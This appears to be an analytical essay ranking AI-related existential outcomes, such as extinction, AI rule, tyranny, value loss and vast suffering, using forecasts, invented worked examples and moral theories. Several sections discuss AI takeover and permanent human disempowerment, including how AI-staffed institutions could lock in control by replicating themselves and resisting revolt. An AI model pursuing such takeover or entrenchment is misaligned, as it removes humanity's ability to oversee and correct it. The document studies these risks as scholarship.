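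Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him more recently as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. This warning doesn't update the breakdown, since loss of control could again end in either death or survival.

Other forecasts from 2026 separate kinds of harm, but their thresholds are far below existential catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm over five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. They gave at least a 10 percent chance to 18 of 24 kinds of risk. One was the centralisation of power, which stayed above 10 percent even when they assumed practical countermeasures. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median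 expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Civilisation could recover from any of these harms, so the figures are weak evidence of how likely permanent tyranny or extinction is.

### A model with three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat existential catastrophe as a family of three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. They start from a specified dangerous process involving AI, which they call F. It could be a sudden attack or a slow transfer of decisions to machines. For each endpoint, they define the probability of avoiding it if F occurs:

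Q_bio = P(no human extinction | F)

Q_civ = P(no irreversible collapse | F)

Q_agency = P(no permanent loss of human influence | F)

The vertical line means "given". A Q_bio of 0.95 means a 5 percent chance of extinction if F occurs, but it doesn't measure how likely F is. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these probabilities. Estimating them requires defining F and each endpoint, choosing a period, and finding evidence about which safeguards would fail and what survivors could still rebuild.

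Multiplying the three numbers usually doesn't give the chance of avoiding all three endpoints, because the endpoints aren't independent. Extinction, for example, always brings loss of influence. Suppose the numbers are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. Their product is 0.684, which implies a 32 percent risk of at least one endpoint. But if collapse, like extinction, always brought loss of influence, the combined risk would be only 20 percent, the same as the risk of losing influence.

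The model also allows for existential outcomes that don't begin with a disaster:

total risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q_cat) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q_cat is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If such a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance and Q_cat is 0.90, the chance of a catastrophe that leads to one of the endpoints is 2 percent. If gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe adds another 3 percent, the total is 5 percent, and a forecaster who considered only sudden disasters would miss more than half of it.

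Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing influence from being unable to recover it. People might have little control over an economy run by AI systems but still be able to replace those systems. Similarly, a society that hasn't recovered after a century may recover in the next. Showing that a loss is permanent therefore requires evidence that recovery will remain impossible, which is much harder to find than evidence of severe damage.

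Their three endpoints cover only part of the comparison, since value loss, virtual withdrawal and vast suffering have none of their own. They class human extinction as existential because they assume it also ends humanity's prospects, and say that anyone who expects worthy successors would have to revise this.

### Outcomes without a usable probability

A probability is useful for ranking only if it has a clearly defined event, a period and some reasoning that links the evidence to the number. Estimates of extinction from AI at least concern a clear event, but they range from about 3 percent in a century to 70 percent in three years. One estimate of permanent disempowerment is Carlsmith's, which rests on explicit premises but includes takeovers that kill people. Another is the remainder from Christiano's subtraction.

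Value loss, virtual withdrawal, vast suffering and permanent tyranny have no reliable probability estimates. MacAskill's figure of 5 to 10 percent for flourishing is an average share of value, not the chance of an event, and it depends on how he weighs different moral views. Soares's odds for dystopias are off-the-cuff guesses, and Turchin and Denkenberger give no figure for mass withdrawal. Portfolio reports that around 70 percent of the researchers in the 2024 survey were substantially or extremely concerned that authoritarian rulers would use AI to control their populations, but people can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely.

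More surveys might help with forecasts of tyranny and vast suffering, which forecasters could define fairly precisely. Value loss and virtual withdrawal are harder to forecast because people disagree about what would count as a loss. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models in *Why They Disagree* to analyse the reasoning of guests on a long-running interview podcast. On existential risk, opposing guests mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. When guests discussed AI's effects on human relationships, they disagreed more about values and about what counts as genuine connection.

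The same would happen with a forecast of virtual withdrawal. Two people could agree exactly on how many hours a day people will spend in virtual worlds in 2200, yet one could put the probability of the loss at 0 percent and the other at 100 percent.

### How AI could make a society last for millions of years

Every large human institution has changed or disappeared, which is a good reason to doubt that a tyranny or a mistaken set of values could last forever. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that this record may be a poor guide once AI can do everything that humans can. They are writing about lock-in, a state of the world that can hardly be changed for a very long time once it has been reached. Their argument has four steps:

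1. Values can be stored without decay. Founders die and later generations reinterpret their words, but computers can copy digital information and correct errors in it. An institution could preserve a written constitution along with AI systems, or even digital copies of its founders, that understand what the constitution was supposed to mean.
2. AI systems can keep applying those values. If developers can make AI systems loyal to a chosen set of goals, these systems can fill every important post. The institution can restart earlier versions to check whether later ones have drifted.
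3. The institution can survive accidents and revolts. It can keep copies of its systems in many places, and it doesn't depend on soldiers or officials who might change sides.
4. Nobody outside can overthrow it. If the institution begins with overwhelming economic and military power, it can stop any rival from growing strong enough to threaten it.

"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that it would be technically possible for an institution based on artificial general intelligence to pursue almost any set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. This conclusion does not address whether such an outcome is likely or desirable.

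A small calculation shows why digital storage makes such a difference. Suppose each copy of a constitution has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in any year, independently of the others. At the end of each year, the institution restores every copy to the majority version, so it loses the original only if most copies are corrupted in the same year. The yearly chance of that is about 1 in 3,400 with 3 copies, about 1 in 80 million with 9, and less than 1 in a trillion with 15.

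The argument is weakest in assuming that the copies fail independently. If they all share a flaw, extra copies give no protection against it. A shared fault with a one-in-a-million chance of striking each year would have a 63 percent chance of striking at least once in a million years. Identical AI guards could share such a flaw, and so could the earlier versions that check them.

The argument also depends on solving alignment, since an institution that can't control its AI systems can't use them to preserve its values. If alignment isn't solved, a stable human tyranny would be less likely, but AI systems might take over instead. Those systems would face a similar problem when they built their own successors.

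Another objection is that an institution could preserve its founders' values and still not know how to apply them. It may be unclear how a constitution that protects "persons" applies to minds that merge or make a million copies of themselves. The institution could let its AI systems reflect on such cases, but they may then move away from the founders' views. If it forbids reflection, it may handle new situations badly. Stored copies of the founders would help only if they could understand the new cases and would agree about them.

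The fourth step may be the hardest to achieve. Someone must first gain overwhelming power, or most of the powerful countries must agree to create an institution that has it. Aliens could also interfere eventually, and founders might choose to leave room for later generations to change course. These obstacles make lock-in less likely, but they don't show that it is impossible.

Even a modest chance of near-perfect stability matters when estimating how long a regime will last. Suppose a new world government has a 90 percent chance of being an ordinary regime, with a 1 percent chance of falling each year, and a 10 percent chance of being so secure that its yearly risk is one in a billion. An ordinary regime would have an even chance of falling within 69 years. But the chance that the government is still in power after a million years would be almost exactly 10 percent, nearly all of it from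 the possibility that the regime is the secure kind. Although the history of fallen empires is strong evidence about ordinary regimes, it is weak evidence about governments that no longer need people.

### What would hold each outcome in place

An outcome can be much more likely to begin than to last. If global tyranny has a 10 percent chance of beginning and one such tyranny in five would be permanent, the chance of permanent tyranny is 2 percent. If extinction has a 3 percent chance, it is more likely than permanent tyranny, even though tyranny is more than three times as likely to begin. The 3 percent isn't reduced in the same way because extinction is always permanent.

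| Outcome | Could those affected reverse it? | What would make it last |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction with nothing after it | No | Nothing further |
| Replacement by AI | No | Nothing further, as far as the dead are concerned |
| Permanent disempowerment | Only if AI systems lost power or gave it back | AI systems that could keep control and went on wanting it |
| Tyranny | Yes, by revolt, reform or a better successor | Loyal AI systems that replaced soldiers, officials and heirs |
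| Value loss under human rule | Yes, if later generations changed their minds | Fixed values, binding early decisions or used-up resources |
| Virtual withdrawal | Yes, if any group left and rebuilt | An authority or shared values that restrained every such group |
| Vast suffering | They might end it, but couldn't undo it | The same enforcement as tyranny, or AI systems that went on causing it |

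If AI replaces humanity, the loss of humanity is permanent, but what the AI systems do with the universe may still change. Systems that begin by making worthless objects might later change their goals and create happy lives, or systems with harmless goals might become cruel. If they learn to preserve their values in the way Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, their initial goals will matter much more.

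Value loss is unusual because it can become irreversible without anyone trying to maintain it. If people use a star's energy badly, they can't get it back when they learn of their mistake. Someone who owns a distant galaxy under an agreement that nobody can cancel may never need an army to defend bad plans for it. But as long as most resources remain unclaimed and unused, a society can hold mistaken values for thousands of years and lose very little of what it could eventually achieve.

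Virtual withdrawal is the outcome least able to sustain itself. To last, it would need much the same means of control as a tyranny, even if nearly everyone inside was happy.

Vast suffering can be among the worst outcomes even if it is temporary. As in Greaves's case of the sadist, the world might return to normal and achieve nearly all its potential, but the victims would still have suffered.

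## Which assumptions change the order?

Two people who agree on how likely and how lasting each outcome is could still rank the outcomes in opposite orders if they disagree about what makes a future good. The invented example below keeps the probabilities fixed and changes only the moral view. The best future counts as 1 and an empty universe as 0, and expected loss is an outcome's probability multiplied by its distance from 1. In this example, extinction leaves nothing behind, and the AI systems that rule the survivors create nothing of value elsewhere. The outcomes listed have a combined probability of 61 percent, and the best future has the other 39 percent.

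| Outcome | Probability | Value, unbounded view | Value, bounded view | Expected loss, unbounded | Expected loss, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Survivors under AI rule | 10% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Contented but flawed human future | 40% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Virtual withdrawal on Earth | 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Vast suffering | 1% | −1 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

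Vast suffering is the worst outcome on both views if it happens, since it is 2 points below the best future and no other outcome is more than 1 point below. But it is so unlikely in this example that no outcome has a smaller expected loss. The contented but flawed future has the largest expected loss, 0.36 or 0.08 depending on the view, mainly because it is the most likely.

The middle of the order depends on the moral view. On the unbounded view, AI rule comes second, with twice the expected loss of extinction. On the bounded view, where value approaches a ceiling, extinction comes second and AI rule ties for last place, because the survivors keep 80 percent of what matters. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead recommends a bounded scale so that the pursuit of infinitely good outcomes doesn't override everything else. He thinks reducing existential risk could still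 be the top global priority on such a scale, but that this becomes "much less obvious".

Giving suffering extra weight moves the last row up the ranking. If suffering counts ten times as much, the row's value falls to −10 and its distance from the best future grows to 11. Its expected loss rises to 0.11, which puts it second on the unbounded view and first on the bounded one. It ranks first on the unbounded view only if the weight exceeds 35.

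The comparison also changes if it starts from extinction instead of the best future. The flawed future, which is a large loss compared with the best future, then becomes a gain. It adds 0.04 to the expected value on the unbounded view and 0.32 on the bounded one, and vast suffering is the only loss left in the table.

Changing the starting point doesn't change which policy is better. The next table shows the gain from moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another.

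| Change | Gain, unbounded | Gain, bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to flawed future | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| AI rule to flawed future | 0.001 | 0 |
| Flawed future to best future | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Vast suffering to extinction | 0.010 | 0.010 |

On the unbounded view, perfecting a flawed future is worth nine times as much as turning extinction into a flawed future, but on the bounded view it is worth only a quarter as much. Moving one percentage point of probability out of vast suffering gains more than any other change in the table, even though vast suffering has a small expected loss. However, its probability is only one percentage point to begin with, and the table leaves out how hard each change would be to achieve.

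### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

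If only deaths count, most people are right that the first difference is larger. In a world of 8 billion people, going from peace to a war that kills 99% of them adds 7.92 billion deaths, and going from that war to one that kills everyone adds 80 million. Counting future lives reverses the order. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that about 500 trillion people could still live if humanity survived another 10 million years with a stable population. Only the war that kills everyone would prevent those lives, so the second difference would be about 63,000 times as large as the first. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden call this the long-run argument and say it has driven published estimates of how cost-effective it is to prevent asteroid impacts, climate change and pandemics.

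The long-run argument assumes that the survivors recover. If the remaining 1 percent never rebuilt the population, the first war would remove 99 percent of all future lives and the second only another 1 percent. The first difference would again be greater, and the first war would itself be an existential catastrophe.

The disagreement is sharper over a fourth outcome, in which nobody dies but AI systems take permanent control, look after everyone on Earth and waste the rest of the universe. If only deaths count, this is as good as peace. On an unbounded view, it is almost as bad as the war that kills everyone, and far worse than a war that kills 99 percent and leads to a full recovery. Few people would choose nearly 8 billion deaths over a comfortable life under AI rule. Someone with an unbounded view can say that starting that war would be wrong even for the sake of a better future, but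 must still regard the war as the better outcome.

### Three views of extinction by AI

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres asked why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone, and divided the possible answers into three groups. The groups depend on the difference between going extinct, a process that people experience, and being extinct, the condition that follows.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad. Torres, who holds a qualified version of this view, imagines an AI system that uses good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children. Humanity disappears over about 120 years without coercion, and an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in that. A violent takeover would be terrible for the same reasons as any other mass killing. If the AI system killed everyone instantly and painlessly, how bad that was would depend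 on whether death harms the person who dies, which followers of Epicurus deny.

A violent extinction is still a serious matter on equivalence views. Torres points out that people in most disasters can comfort one another with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. People who knew it was the end might feel a despair that no ordinary disaster causes, and this suffering would count too.

On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what is missing afterwards. These losses could include the happiness of future people, art and friendship, unfinished projects such as a complete theory of the universe, and anyone's memory of the dead. If humans are alone in the universe, their extinction might also remove the only beings able to act for moral reasons. Even the gentle extinction by persuasion would be a tragedy on these views. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick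 wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some think life contains too much suffering, while others want to protect the rest of nature from humans. Most still oppose killing. David Benatar, for example, accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people choose not to have children, but not a "killing-extinction". Most pro-extinctionists would therefore consider a violent AI takeover horrific while it was happening, but would think the situation had improved once nobody was left.

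All three groups can agree that a violent takeover would be very bad, but they have different reasons to fear the outcomes that people survive. For an equivalence theorist, a permanent tyranny could easily be worse than a voluntary extinction, since it would harm every generation that lived under it. A further-loss theorist would have to say which loss matters most, because art, friendship and the memory of the dead could all survive under AI rule, while most of the happiness that humanity could have created in space would be lost. A pro-extinctionist would rank most outcomes with survivors below an empty universe, but would have little reason to welcome AI successors if those successors could suffer as humans do.

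### Counting only people who already exist

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. The strictest form counts only people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) explores what this form implies, comparing the development of superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die without a medical revolution, so a dangerous technology that might bring one could be a good bet for them.

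The reasoning is simple if only life expectancy counts. Suppose, as an invented example, that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,000. If p is the probability that developing it kills everyone at once, people gain on average whenever:

(1 − p) × 1,000 > 40

This holds for any risk below 96 percent. Bostrom's simplest model breaks even at a risk of about 97 percent, though it leaves out many important factors. His other models allow for progress in safety research, a preference for earlier benefits, and extra years being worth less to people who already have many. Bostrom still finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving priority to the worst off further strengthens the case for an early launch.

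Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shocked many readers who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But Bostrom doesn't present the paper's conclusion as his overall view. The forum version says that other important factors would have to be considered, including the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who don't exist yet.

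One reader compared the most extreme version of the gamble to killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live much longer, and thought the gamble was even worse. An average can be the same whether a few people certainly survive or probably nobody does. Existing people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that continues after them. Much less risk would be acceptable under a person-affecting view that included these wishes.

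Counting only existing people changes the order in the worked comparison. Suppose they score 1 in the best future, 0 if they die immediately, and 0.95 in the contented but flawed future. The expected loss from the flawed future then falls from 0.36 to 0.02 (0.40 × 0.05). If survivors score 0.9 under AI rule and in virtual withdrawal, the expected losses from those outcomes are 0.01 and 0.005. Extinction still has an expected loss of 0.05, so it now ranks first among the four outcomes.

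The strict form of the person-affecting view implausibly implies that vast suffering doesn't count if all the victims are minds that don't exist yet, however many there are. Someone can avoid this by accepting the asymmetry that creating a miserable person is bad but failing to create a happy one is not. Vast suffering then ranks as the worst outcome again, while leaving galaxies unsettled still doesn't count as a loss.

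### One good, several goods and floors

The order also depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain. Many people, including most of those who would refuse Nozick's experience machine, think a good life contains several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and control over one's own life. They have to decide whether a large amount of one good can make up for the near absence of another.

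Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that below certain thresholds it can't. More entertainment, for instance, doesn't automatically make up for coercion or the loss of basic health. Ruan, who works at Harvard University's Human Flourishing Program, proposes four kinds of floor:

- Basic flourishing, which includes health, material security and protection from severe isolation.
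- Agency, which includes freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent and the ability to leave.
- Distribution, so that small benefits to many people can't hide severe harm to a minority.
- The planet, because money can't recreate the natural systems that people depend on.

Trade-offs between goods are acceptable above the floors if made openly. A companion paper, *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), turns this into a rule for approving uses of AI. The total benefit must be positive, no important part of flourishing may fall below an agreed threshold, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under different weights and time horizons, and no feasible alternative should do better.

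Both papers are about judging how companies and governments use AI, and neither ranks humanity's long-term futures. But the difference between floors and sums also matters when ranking those futures. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Future | Pleasure | Security | Relationships | Agency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private virtual worlds | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
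| Benevolent AI guardian that nobody can remove | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Contented but flawed human future | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A hedonist would choose the private worlds, and someone who averages the four goods would choose the guardian. If every good must score at least 0.3, only the flawed human future is acceptable, because the private worlds score too low on relationships and the guardian scores too low on agency. Multiplying the scores, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, also puts the human future first.

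This result depends on the floor. If it were 0.05, all three futures would pass and the guardian would win again. People would therefore need to agree on the thresholds before using them. Ruan wants the people affected to take part in setting them, but most of those affected by humanity's long-term future don't exist yet.

A simple veto also doesn't rank the failures. Like Bostrom's maxipok rule, it only separates acceptable futures from unacceptable ones. Life under the guardian and extinction would both be unacceptable, though most people would much prefer the guardian. Ruan mentions steep penalties as an alternative. These would allow a ranking, because a future slightly below one floor would lose less than a future far below all of them. But if the penalties are finite, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them, which is what the floors were supposed to prevent.

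### What the public thinks about extinction and near-extinction

For 35 years, nobody seems to have tested Parfit's prediction about most people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 British adults to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent or between 80 and 100 percent. Those who chose the latter counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

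The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the question. The first was the plain question. In the second, the victims were zebras, and in the third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the fourth, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. In the fifth, humanity would have a very long and much happier future unless everyone died.

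Schubert and colleagues repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They repeated only the first and last with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. The table shows the share of participants giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
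|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer. The zebra and sterility versions suggest that people answer this way partly because they think mainly about the catastrophe's victims. When they feel less strongly about the victims, or when nobody is killed, more of them notice what is special about losing everyone. The American sterility result is weaker evidence because it fell just short of statistical significance.

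The researchers suggest that people might agree with Parfit more often if they thought about the question carefully. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder specified which consequences to consider, so some participants may have guessed what answer the researchers had in mind. The plain version also didn't mention recovery. Someone who doubted that civilisation could recover from losing 80 percent of humanity might reasonably think the first difference was greater.

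The version with a very good future changes the facts people are told to assume rather than the moral view. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad only in that version may already have cared about the future but expected it to be mediocre. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and that those who expected a better future considered extinction worse.

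In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether human extinction within the next century would be bad, and why. Between 66 and 70 percent in each sample said it would be bad, 7 to 9 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The strongest reasons for considering it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two concern losses beyond the deaths themselves, so many people do care about those losses, even if they don't think of them first when comparing death tolls.

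People don't seem to set their priorities by multiplying probability by badness, as the worked comparison does. In one of the surveys, 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, and reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate study, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, including practice problems. The training didn't change the priority they gave extinction, but it did lower their median estimate of the probability of extinction this century to 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the untrained group.

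The researchers consider several explanations. Participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or their priorities may be hard to change. Whichever is right, these studies can't be used to rank the six outcomes. Participants answered questions about extinction in general or compared it with a disaster that left some people alive. None were asked to compare it with AI rule, virtual withdrawal or a mediocre human future.

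### Moral uncertainty and keeping options open

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right, and who gives equal weight to the unbounded and bounded views in the worked comparison, would value the flawed future at 0.45, with an expected loss of 0.22. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this kind of uncertainty to argue against dividing futures sharply into very good and very bad ones. A future that is nearly worthless on one view and excellent on another gets a value in between.

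In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom recommends postponing the question. People today may be badly confused about what is valuable, so he wants humanity to preserve, and if possible improve, its ability to recognise value and steer toward it. The benefit of being able to choose later with better information is called option value.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that only pleasure matters and a 50 percent chance that achievement and contact with reality matter too.

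| Decision | Only pleasure matters | Other goods matter too | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent life in virtual worlds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Permanent life outside them | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Choose after learning the answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Let q be the probability that later generations will learn the answer and act on it. If they otherwise end up with one of the permanent choices, then:

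value of waiting = 0.5 + 0.3q

Waiting does little harm if its only effect is to reduce the resources that can be reached. A million-year delay would put about 0.02 percent of them out of reach, so on an unbounded view it would be worthwhile if q were more than about 1 in 3,000. But waiting could also increase the risk of extinction. If it added one percentage point to that risk, q would have to be more than about 1 in 60 for the delay to be worthwhile.

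Counting option value makes irreversible outcomes rank as worse, because they remove the chance of improvement. Permanent life in virtual worlds and a trial period in them might look equally good today, but only people in the trial could leave if they found it was a mistake. Similarly, if the inhabitants of the contented but flawed future have a one in three chance of turning it into the best future, its value on the unbounded view rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and its expected loss falls from 0.36 to 0.24. If its values are locked in, the expected loss stays at 0.36. Extinction leaves people no chance to improve their future, and permanent disempowerment leaves them hardly any.

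Some people also use option value to argue for preventing extinction even if they aren't sure that the future will be good. If humanity survives, it can decide to end civilisation later, whereas extinction can't be reversed. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that if the future goes very badly, its inhabitants are unlikely to be able or willing to reflect carefully and stop. The decision would belong to whoever was in power, and a cruel or indifferent ruler would probably decide worse than people could today. Brauner (2018) also considers the argument weak, but favours reducing extinction risk for other reasons.

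The option might be worth very little in such a case. In the worked comparison, ending a future of vast suffering would raise its value from −1 to 0. If those in charge would do this in only 1 percent of cases, the option would add 0.0001 to the expected value of the future as a whole, while the risk of vast suffering subtracts 0.01. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks people give option value far too much weight when they argue that even a 1 percent credence in views favouring survival makes preventing extinction a top priority.

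This objection is much weaker against Bostrom's case for avoiding early, irreversible choices. People who still control their future and want to get it right can use the time to learn, whereas a secure tyrant may not want to.
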